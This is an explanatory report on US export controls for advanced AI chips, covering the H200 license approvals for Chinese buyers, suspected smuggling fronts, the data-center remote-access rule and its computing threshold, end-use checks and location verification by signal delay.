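A willful violation is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In civil cases, BIS doesn't have to prove willfulness, and the maximum fine is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting.

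For large chip orders, the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction. At the reported price of $27,000 each, 75,000 H200s cost about $2 billion, so the maximum fine for selling them illegally would be about $4 billion. A ban on exports would hurt Nvidia much more, but BIS would have good reason to hesitate before cutting foreign customers off from the main supplier of American AI chips.

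### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

The H200 licenses are a good test of these duties because the applicants had to identify the buyers and BIS had to approve them before any chips shipped. According to Inquisitr, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. The companies had an interest in a low rating, and identical ratings can't help officials decide which sales to examine more closely.

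Four approved buyers are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. The department added Tencent in January 2025, well before BIS approved any H200s for the company. It added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, four weeks after the committee's records end, as *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026) reported on June 8.

| Company | Added to the list | Chips approved by May 11, 2026 |
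|---|---|---|
| Tencent | January 2025 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | June 2026 | 43,000 |
| BYD | June 2026 | 4,000 |

Only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. Tencent's chips made up 17 percent of the total, while those of all four companies together made up 31 percent. A seller that checked the list for Alibaba in April 2026 would not have found it.

The list also has limited legal force. It bars companies from Defense Department contracts but imposes no formal sanctions, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026). The January rule does not mention the list. Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the label, Liu reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (2026).

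Still, the listing is directly relevant because the applicant has to confirm that the buyer is not a military end user. The Defense Department had already published its view that Tencent had military ties, so Nvidia and AMD needed a good reason to reach a different conclusion under BIS's definition, and BIS needed one to accept it. The department listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD later, but that doesn't entirely excuse those approvals. It can review chip license applications, so it had an opportunity to object to the three companies before it listed them.

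### Installers with empty offices

The committee also raised doubts about Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms that were to help supply the chips. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said Nvidia's applications named both, and he called them suspected "smuggling fronts" and "fake companies".

The New York Times had reported earlier in November that both firms had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions, according to Inquisitr. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes the sanctioned companies as Chinese military suppliers. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, describes New Matrix as a Beijing firm with ties to the blacklisted company Wise Road and reports that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. Neither New Matrix nor the other firm answered CNBC's requests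 for comment.

An empty office does not prove smuggling, since a small firm might do its assembly in a rented workshop or at the customer's site. In its press release, the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote of "possible chip-smuggling fronts", which was more careful than its chairman's wording. But an empty office is a warning sign that a seller should notice, and a visit to the address would have revealed it. If the reports are accurate, either nobody visited or what they found didn't stop the application.

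The January rule makes this kind of mistake easier to make. It requires information about the ultimate consignee's customer checks and physical security, but not about those of a firm that assembles the servers along the way. Such a firm may hold thousands of chips and could deliver some of them to a different user in China.

### The report of hurried approvals

The Information's November 2026 report of pressure to speed up H200 approvals raises doubts about whether BIS catches what sellers miss, as it is supposed to. According to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), two of the report's three sources said that Jeffrey Kessler had told staff in some cases to approve exports over other departments' objections.

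Approving a license over another department's objection is not improper in itself, since the other departments can appeal. It would be more serious if Kessler's instructions kept them from appealing, or if they had objected to sales to buyers whose details nobody had checked.

BIS and Nvidia responded that week to the committee's release, not to The Information's report. BIS said the January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). It told CNBC that several agencies consult on its decisions. Nvidia said its limited shipments were "legal and authorized", after a review that took more than six months and ended in strict conditions.

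A review of that length doesn't sound rushed, although Kessler could have applied pressure near the end. Officials could also have consulted other departments and then overruled them, which would fit the report. Neither statement described any checks on Maginfra or New Matrix. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny".

### Who should have to know

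*Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Mast accused Kessler of having "outsourced" his oversight to Nvidia. The Commerce Department replied that Kessler had made export controls stronger than ever and that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. This is a large increase, but the 2025 total is only about the price of 12,000 H200s. Penalties also come after a violation, while Mast's complaint is about who checks the buyers beforehand.

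Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem is too complex, and asked for a partnership between industry and government. He said Nvidia already had a global team that vets sales, and that it had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Nvidia's board has also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

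The argument is strong for resale. Once a server has passed through a distributor and a leasing company, Nvidia may have no contract with the firm that runs it and no right to enter the building. The government can subpoena records, use intelligence and compare what different sellers report about the same buyer.

The objection that Nvidia can't police every resale is much weaker for the first sale. Nvidia's best chips have been scarce, so it can choose its customers and refuse a distributor that won't name the end user. The objection is also much weaker for the firms Nvidia names in a license application. Nvidia did not need to police every resale to check whether Maginfra had a working office.

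Lawmakers have also pressed for stronger checks earlier in the supply chain. On August 6, 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to Kessler about foundries, which make chips for other companies. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own products and passed them to Huawei, which was under a strict US export ban. Moolenaar put the value of the orders at about $500 million and TSMC's potential penalty at $1 billion, which is consistent with the maximum penalty of twice the transaction value.

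BIS responded to this case in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry must now presume that any chip it makes with 16-nanometer or more advanced technology is a restricted AI chip that needs a license, unless an exception applies. A foundry therefore gains little from not knowing about its customer, because without that information it must treat the chip as restricted.

Moolenaar worried that foundries might think the rule had lapsed, because its worldwide license requirement had first appeared in the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing. He believed that TSMC and others were still complying, but asked BIS to confirm the requirement in guidance or restate it when formally withdrawing the Diffusion Rule. He also asked for a staff briefing on any diversion caused by foundries not following the rule.

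A foundry can overcome the presumption with technical evidence, such as confirmation from an approved packaging company that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip. A similar presumption would be harder to apply to finished chips, because Nvidia cannot learn from measuring an H200 what a distributor's customer will do with it next year.

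## Parent companies and rented computing

A Chinese company can use American chips without bringing them to China if a subsidiary abroad buys them or a foreign data center rents them out. BIS has required a license for the subsidiary's purchase since November 2023. It did not generally require one for rentals until November 2026, and small rentals still don't need one.

### The headquarters test

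BIS's first chip controls, in October 2022, depended mostly on where the chips were going. A Chinese cloud company could avoid the destination-based controls by having its Singapore subsidiary buy chips for a data center in Singapore. BIS closed this route with a headquarters test, in a rule published in the Federal Register on October 25, 2023. From November 17, 2023, sellers needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, wherever the company operated.

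Suppose a Shanghai company owns a Hong Kong holding company, which owns a Singapore firm that orders servers for Malaysia. The seller has to trace the ownership up to Shanghai, and it needs a license even for a single server.

The test is based on parent companies, so it misses weaker ties. A Shanghai fund that owns 30 percent of a Singaporean company is normally just a shareholder, not a parent. A start-up with no Chinese parent may also pass if it moves its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore. If a Chinese buyer has a local businessman hold the shares on paper, the company will appear in the register as locally owned.

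### Was there a gap after May 2025?

The AI Diffusion Rule made the test less certain. BIS used the rule to move the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section of its regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026; Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*). After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, companies asked whether the relocated requirement still applied. If it didn't, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Blackwell chips without a license.

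BIS took more than a year to answer. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, it said the 2023 requirement still applied to these subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity. A legal alert on Mondaq says more firmly that the requirement "remains fully in force" and that BIS had only promised not to enforce certain new obligations from the Diffusion Rule.

 

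The case for a legal gap is weak. BIS left the text in its regulations until November 2026, and an agency doesn't repeal a regulation by announcing that it won't enforce it. The subsidiary's purchase therefore needed a license throughout, either under the old test or under the broader worldwide requirement that had absorbed it. For a year, though, companies had no clear statement that BIS would act on violations.

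Because the guidance explains an existing requirement, BIS could still fine a seller for an unlicensed shipment made in between, for example in the autumn of 2025. But prosecutors would find it harder to prove a willful crime if the seller had relied on the May 2025 announcement.

### Why renting needed no license

BIS concluded in January 2009 that the service of providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also did not consider it an export when a foreign customer used software on an American server but couldn't download it.

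So a Shanghai start-up needed a license to buy a single H200 for a Malaysian data center, but it could generally rent thousands of them there without a license. The two opinions also give data centers an obvious defense against BIS's contested claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. An operator that lied to its supplier about who would use the chips would have a weaker case.

### The license requirement for data centers

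The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 controls the chips sent to a data center, not the rental contract. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know a data center will use them to give companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there count too. Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has considerably narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it.

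The requirement applies to data centers in both allied and risky countries. It does not seem to cover data centers in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H200s in Virginia without triggering it.

Suppliers can't avoid the requirement by putting the chips in a foreign-made server. US rules often exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here. The requirement also covers related software and technology, though not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

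BIS reviews these applications case by case, while purchases face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting 1,000 H200s in Malaysia than of buying them there. This difference has some logic, because a data center can cut off a tenant but can't easily take chips away from their owner. Still, the rule fits poorly with John Moolenaar's statement for the Select Committee on the CCP that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", since Chinese companies can rent small amounts of them without permission and large amounts with it.

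### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can rent 757 H200s to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold of 12 million TPP, but one more would bring the total to 12,000,656. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks have a TPP of about 40,000 each, so about 300 of them reach the threshold. Four full racks hold 288 chips and stay below it, while a fifth would exceed it.

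| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips below or at the threshold | Full servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 servers of 8 |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | About 574 | 71 servers of 8 |
| B200 in an eight-chip server | About 36,000 | About 333 | 41 servers of 8 |
| Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack | About 40,000 | About 300 | 4 racks of 72 |

This is a small amount for a commercial data center. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 per chip, 758 H200s cost about $20 million, and their servers draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year under its small-order exception, and about 1 percent of the 75,000 chips that officials have been willing to license to a single buyer inside China.

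TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not its total use over time. A company that rents 750 H200s for a year gets about 6.6 million chip-hours and stays under the threshold. Renting 7,500 H200s for about five weeks would provide the same number of chip-hours, but the data center would need a license.

### What a data center has to count

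A cloud company can easily count the computing power it rents out, because its billing records already show which customer has which chips. It multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's TPP and adds up the results. Finding out which customers are Chinese is much harder, because the company needs to know each customer's ultimate parent and, if the customer is a reseller, who rents from it.

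Take a Malaysian data center that rents out 2,050 H200s:

| Customer | H200s rented | H200s that count | TPP that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up in Shanghai | 300 | 300 | 4,749,600 |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | 250 | 250 | 3,958,000 |
| Singapore reseller, with Chinese customers on 250 chips | 400 | 250 | 3,958,000 |
| Chinese retailer, for product recommendations only | 600 | 0 | 0 |
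| Malaysian bank | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,050 | 800 | 12,665,600 |

The reseller's Chinese customers count toward the operator's total because the rule covers indirect as well as direct access, and they put the operator over the license threshold. If the operator looked only at its direct customers, it would count 550 chips, or about 8.7 million TPP, and wrongly conclude that it needs no license.

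However, the operator's duty depends on what it knows. It can't simply avoid asking, because BIS also requires "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in the restricted countries. This inquiry is broader than the headquarters test and should reveal the Shanghai fund that holds 30 percent of the shares. But if the reseller lies convincingly, the data center can exceed the threshold without knowing it, and the reseller, which does know, never handles a chip.

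The count can also change when a customer gets a new owner, even if the computers stay the same. If a Chinese company buys a Singaporean start-up that already rents 800 H200s, the data center's count rises from zero to 12.7 million TPP on the day the sale closes. An operator therefore has to keep checking its customers' ownership after they sign up.

The rule can be read as applying the threshold to all restricted customers combined or to each one separately. Morrison Foerster applies it to the computing power a data center provides to restricted "companies", which suggests a combined total. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H200s each would require a license. BIS's introduction refers to access for "an entity", which could mean that the threshold applies to each customer separately. A cautious operator will use the combined total because it is the stricter test.

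### Linked data centers and split rentals

BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H200s to Chinese companies provide about 15.8 million TPP together, so they need a license. If the sites operate separately, each provides about 7.9 million TPP and neither needs a license.

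The firm advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for comments to BIS.

A determined customer could still rent from many unconnected data centers. Renting 750 H200s from each of 20 data centers would give it 15,000 chips, almost 20 times the threshold, even if every operator counted correctly. As with the small-order exception, nobody sees the total unless BIS collects the figures.

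Splitting chips across distant sites is much less useful for training a large model than for running one. During training, the chips have to exchange results constantly, which works poorly over long distances. A finished model is easy to copy to each site, which can then answer its own share of users. The rule is therefore likely to hinder training more than everyday use, although BIS wants to restrict both.

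### Changes of use and the 90-day deadline

A data center may install chips for local customers and later take on Chinese ones. BIS's rules cover this change of use within a foreign country, even though the chips don't move. If the data center starts providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, its owner or operator must get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale, so the restriction also binds a company that buys used servers.

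Data centers that already provided this much computing power before the rule came out must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026 (by February 17, 2027) if they want to continue. Applying by then isn't enough. BIS's ordinary procedure can take 90 days or longer, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

Those that miss it "face future export restrictions". Losing access to American suppliers is a serious threat to a data center that plans to buy new chips every year or two, but it matters less to an operator that has all the chips it needs and expects to close in a few years.

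BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline. It could still change the threshold, but existing data centers risk missing the deadline if they wait for a decision.

### The exception for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use recommender systems to choose which products or videos to show. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to large Chinese internet companies, which need a lot of computing power to make recommendations to customers outside China.

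The exempt chips can be used only for recommender systems, and the exception has reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A retailer that used 600 H200s for recommendations by day and to train a chatbot at night would not qualify.

That is hard to check from outside. The operator can see that the chips are busy but may not be able to tell what they are computing without inspecting the customer's software, which few customers would welcome. Running recommendations on separate clusters would help, because the operator could at least restrict what the customer installs on them.

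### Licenses for five countries

BIS also introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within each country, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

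All five were in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, where each would have had a fixed allocation. They now face individual license decisions instead. BIS also restored its older license requirements for several other groups of countries, so buyers in some other places outside China need permission too.

Sales to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from advance review by BIS if they are reported to it. The exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the reports, according to Morrison Foerster. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

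The exemption covers only the five-country requirement. An American cloud company still needs a license if its Malaysian data center provides too much computing power to Chinese customers.

| Transaction | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys eight H200s for Japan | Yes | Headquarters test |
| A Japanese data center rents 700 H200s to its only Chinese customer | No | Below 12 million TPP |
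| The same data center increases the rental to 1,000 H200s | Yes | Above 12 million TPP |
| A Malaysian cloud company buys H200s for local customers | Yes | Five-country requirement |
| An American cloud company buys H200s for local customers in Malaysia | No, but the sale must be reported | Exemption for US-headquartered companies |
| The American company rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese customer | Yes | Above 12 million TPP |

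### Chips designed by restricted companies

A company that can't buy or rent American chips might design its own and have a foreign foundry make them, as Sophgo did for Huawei. BIS's November rule left foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption that such a chip is restricted if the designer is located, or its parent is headquartered, in a place where AI chips require a license. A Chinese company therefore gains little by opening a design office in Singapore.

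BIS also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on AI model weights. A customer can train a model on rented chips and then download it to China. The main control on this is now the license for the computing power, along with any conditions BIS attaches to it.

### Objections from the countries concerned

Malaysia may have the most at stake of the five, and its government has said the most. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the US rules. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that his ministry planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the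 requirements.

The government also had questions about the licenses and data centers that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The newspaper's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that companies needed clearer guidance too. Their uncertainty is understandable, because much depends on what counts as a link between data centers and whose customers an operator must identify.

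By December, Malaysia's government was less accommodating. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). That leaves little of the five-country requirement, which exempts American firms and restricts investors from elsewhere. Washington can refuse a license without Malaysia's consent, but it needs Malaysia's help to find chips that have gone missing there.

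Johari told parliament that his officials lacked the customer records to provide that help. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), he asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The request is reasonable, though US law generally keeps license applications confidential. The new licenses and monthly reports should give BIS a better list to share if it finds a legal way to do so.

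On December 6, Anwar called the situation "quite worrying" but under control and asked two ministers to assess the impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for not giving evidence on each of the five countries and asks whether better enforcement of the existing rules would have achieved as much as new licenses. For Singapore and Malaysia, BIS could cite the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, but that case doesn't explain why Brazil is on the list.

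Better enforcement also couldn't have stopped legal rentals. Better enforcement might have been enough against smuggling, but officials can investigate a shipment more easily if the seller had to declare the buyer in advance. The drawback is that honest buyers in the five countries now have to wait for a license, while their American competitors don't.

BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the US export control system. It can also put individual companies on the Entity List. These threats give governments a reason to cooperate but could also discourage them from reporting violations they find.

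### China's response and the authorship of the rule

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures without naming any, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes. The rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

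BIS issued the rule, so who wrote it probably makes little difference to its legal force. The practical difficulty falls on BIS's staff, who must use other officials' definitions to decide what counts as a linked data center or an exclusive recommender system. They also have to process the license applications, and they face a February deadline under the rule.

### The Remote Access Security Act

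Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend US export controls directly to remote access. He argued that controlling only physical exports lets China use American technology through the cloud. The House had passed the bill by mid-November 2026, according to ABC News, but it still needed the Senate's approval.

The November rule makes the bill less urgent but doesn't replace it. BIS had to tie its requirement to the export, reexport or transfer of chips, and a data center could argue that accepting a new customer isn't a transfer. A statute that named remote access would settle that argument. It could also let BIS control rentals from data centers inside the United States, and a later administration could not repeal it by issuing another rule.

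## Checking where the chips are after delivery

BIS verifies what sellers and buyers have declared mainly by sending someone to inspect in person. In an end-use check, US officials visit or make inquiries to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and that the recipient is using it as declared. BIS calls a check before shipment a pre-license check and one after shipment a post-shipment verification. A chip's responses to signals sent over a network can also be used to work out roughly where it is. In December 2026 Congress was preparing to vote on a bill that could make this kind of location check a condition of export.

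### How an end-use check works

A check begins when a BIS specialist searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments. Specialists go through millions of records a year, largely by hand and with spreadsheets. A senior BIS official compared this to "finding a needle in a haystack", according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which dealt with goods diverted to Russia and Belarus. The auditors found that specialists chose shipments in different ways. One looked at 12-month-old transactions and another went back as far as five years, by which time a smuggler could have moved the goods several times.

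The specialist then tries to get the license, the invoice, the shipping papers and a product description from the exporter. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges a date with the help of the US embassy. American officials have no general right to enter a building in another country, so they need consent, and asking for it warns a dishonest recipient of the visit.

An export control officer based at a US embassy or consulate usually makes the visit. If the shipment was AI servers, the officer can compare the serial numbers on the paperwork with those on the machines. The label on the case is weak evidence, because someone can take out the board that holds the chips and leave the case in the rack. The officer can get better evidence by having the operator switch the server on and display the chips' own serial numbers, but this takes longer, and the operator controls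 the software that displays them.

The officer recommends a rating, and a BIS supervisor makes the final decision.

| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The recipient is following the license and the rules | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | Add the parties to the Watch List and open an investigative lead |
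| Unverified | The officer could not finish, for example because nobody could find the company | Add the parties to the Watch List and consider them for the Unverified List |

BIS keeps an internal Watch List and looks more closely at later license applications that name any party on it. The Unverified List is public, and exporters can't use license exceptions to supply a company on it.

BIS staff often skipped these last steps. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. In 15 of the 94 unverified cases, BIS never added the party to the Watch List, and in 23 others it took more than a year to do so. One company had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to have received the goods. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

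The favorable ratings are also less reliable than they appear. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that the official files for 111 lacked supporting records or evidence from the site. The specialists could produce more documents for 79 of these when the auditors asked, but the supervisors had often approved the ratings without seeing those documents.

### Officers and budget

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers made about 88 percent of them, or roughly 1,620. The year before, the officers made more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to the findings in a bill posted on Congress.wiki.

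Only 54 of the 1,840 checks came before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-license check per 560 applications. At that rate, it is not very surprising that companies with empty offices could get through the H200 licensing process.

The US had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler told Congress he wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If 12 officers made all 1,620 visits, each made about 135 a year, or between two and three a week. They often cover several countries, and they check all kinds of controlled goods, not only chips.

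The administration asked for $303 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, but the bureau's budget that year was $235 million. For fiscal 2027 it requested $450 million and another 40 officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. At 135 visits each, 40 officers could add about 5,400 checks a year, nearly three times the current total. Recruiting the officers, training them and finding them posts at embassies would take time. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs.

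### Checks inside China

BIS selected only 174 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment checks in fiscal 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
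| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

Over the five years, BIS selected about one export in 14,600 for a check. Most exports to China are ordinary products that need no license, so BIS probably checks sensitive goods more often than this ratio suggests. The absolute number of checks is more informative. Nvidia's revenue suggests that Chinese companies had received about 89,000 H200s by late October 2026, enough to fill about 11,000 servers. If BIS still makes fewer than 200 checks a year in China, those checks have to cover these servers and every other controlled product.

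The auditors found that 99 of the 642 selected checks were still open in BIS's records. Officers had not made the visit in 23 of those cases, which BIS's managers learned from the audit. The other 76 had missed their closing deadlines, and half of these had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had failed to open investigative leads in five cases and to put Chinese parties on the Watch List in 13. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations, but its case system still has no alerts for overdue checks, and the bureau plans to replace the system rather than add them.

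The Chinese government can block visits. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would put a company on the Unverified List if its government blocked a check for 60 days, and could move it to the much more restrictive Entity List after another 60 days. Checks then rose from 62 to 238 in a year. The threat probably helped, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, which would have made visits easier anyway.

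Even when Chinese authorities consent to an inspection, it doesn't show who is using the chips remotely. If a Shanghai cloud company rents its H200s to a military institute, an inspector will still find every server in its place. IAPS considers it nearly impossible to verify end users and end uses once chips are in China, because US exporters can't make sure that Chinese cloud companies check their customers. It also warns that someone could quietly move the chips. A surprise visit might catch that, but BIS can't make one without the Chinese authorities' consent.

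### The odds of noticing missing servers

How likely is an inspector to notice that some servers have gone? Suppose a share *f* of the servers at a site is missing, and the inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random from the delivery list and asks to see those machines. The chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10 percent of a site's servers are missing and the inspector asks to see 20 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. So an inspector doesn't need to count every server. But if officials visit only 5 percent of sites, the chance that they discover the loss at any given site is 0.05 × 0.88, or about 4 percent.

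| Share of servers missing | Servers inspected | Chance of noticing during a visit | Overall chance if officials visit 5% of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 88% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 40 | 99% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 20 | 18% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 20 | Almost 100% | 5.0% |

In the 10 percent case, visiting twice as many sites doubles the overall chance of discovery to 8.8 percent, while inspecting twice as many servers per visit barely raises it. If officials choose 5 percent of sites afresh each year and the servers stay missing, the chance of discovery over five years is about 20 percent.

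The 5 percent figure is only an illustration. BIS tries to choose suspicious shipments, so a badly disguised smuggling operation is more likely to get a visit than an ordinary data center. The formula is also an approximation for very large sites. At a site with 200 servers, 20 of them missing, the chance of noticing is 89 percent instead of 88.

It is especially important that the inspector picks which servers to check from the delivery list, not from the machines the operator chooses to show. The operator must also be unable to bring servers back for the visit or borrow some from another site.

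The calculation's most important assumption is that the inspector can tell a genuine server from a substitute, and smugglers have allegedly used substitutes to fool inspectors. Let *d* be the chance that the inspector recognizes a substitute. If a substitute replaces every missing server, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f × d)^n. When the inspector recognizes only one substitute in ten, the chance of noticing a problem during a visit falls from 88 percent to 18 percent, and the overall chance is below 1 percent. Training inspectors to recognize the real hardware could therefore improve detection more than asking for a longer list of serial numbers.

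### Location from signal delay

Ping-based location verification can provide evidence of a chip's location without an on-site visit. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is different each time.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and nothing can make them go much faster. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in southern Malaysia and a trusted server in Singapore gets its answer after 4 milliseconds. In that time the signal can have covered at most 800 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometers away:

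4 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 400 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip over optical fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even over a radio link at the full speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, a signal can travel at most 600 kilometers and back in 4 milliseconds, so the 4-millisecond answer could not have come from China.

A slow response proves much less than a fast one, because congestion or an indirect cable route can delay the signal. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond may still be in Malaysia. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server, but not that it has gone to China. Even a fast response can be inconclusive near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a chip that responds to a server there in 4 milliseconds could be in Vietnam or China.

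The satellite positioning in phones is more precise than delay measurements, but it works poorly inside data centers, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that delay measurements are precise enough for export controls and harder to fake than satellite positioning.

The weak point is the secret key, which someone with the chip might be able to extract and put in another device that stays in Malaysia and responds to location checks in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, instead proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. The method correctly re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. These results are promising, but they are little evidence yet of how the method would perform on hundreds of thousands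 of chips, or against someone trying to imitate one.

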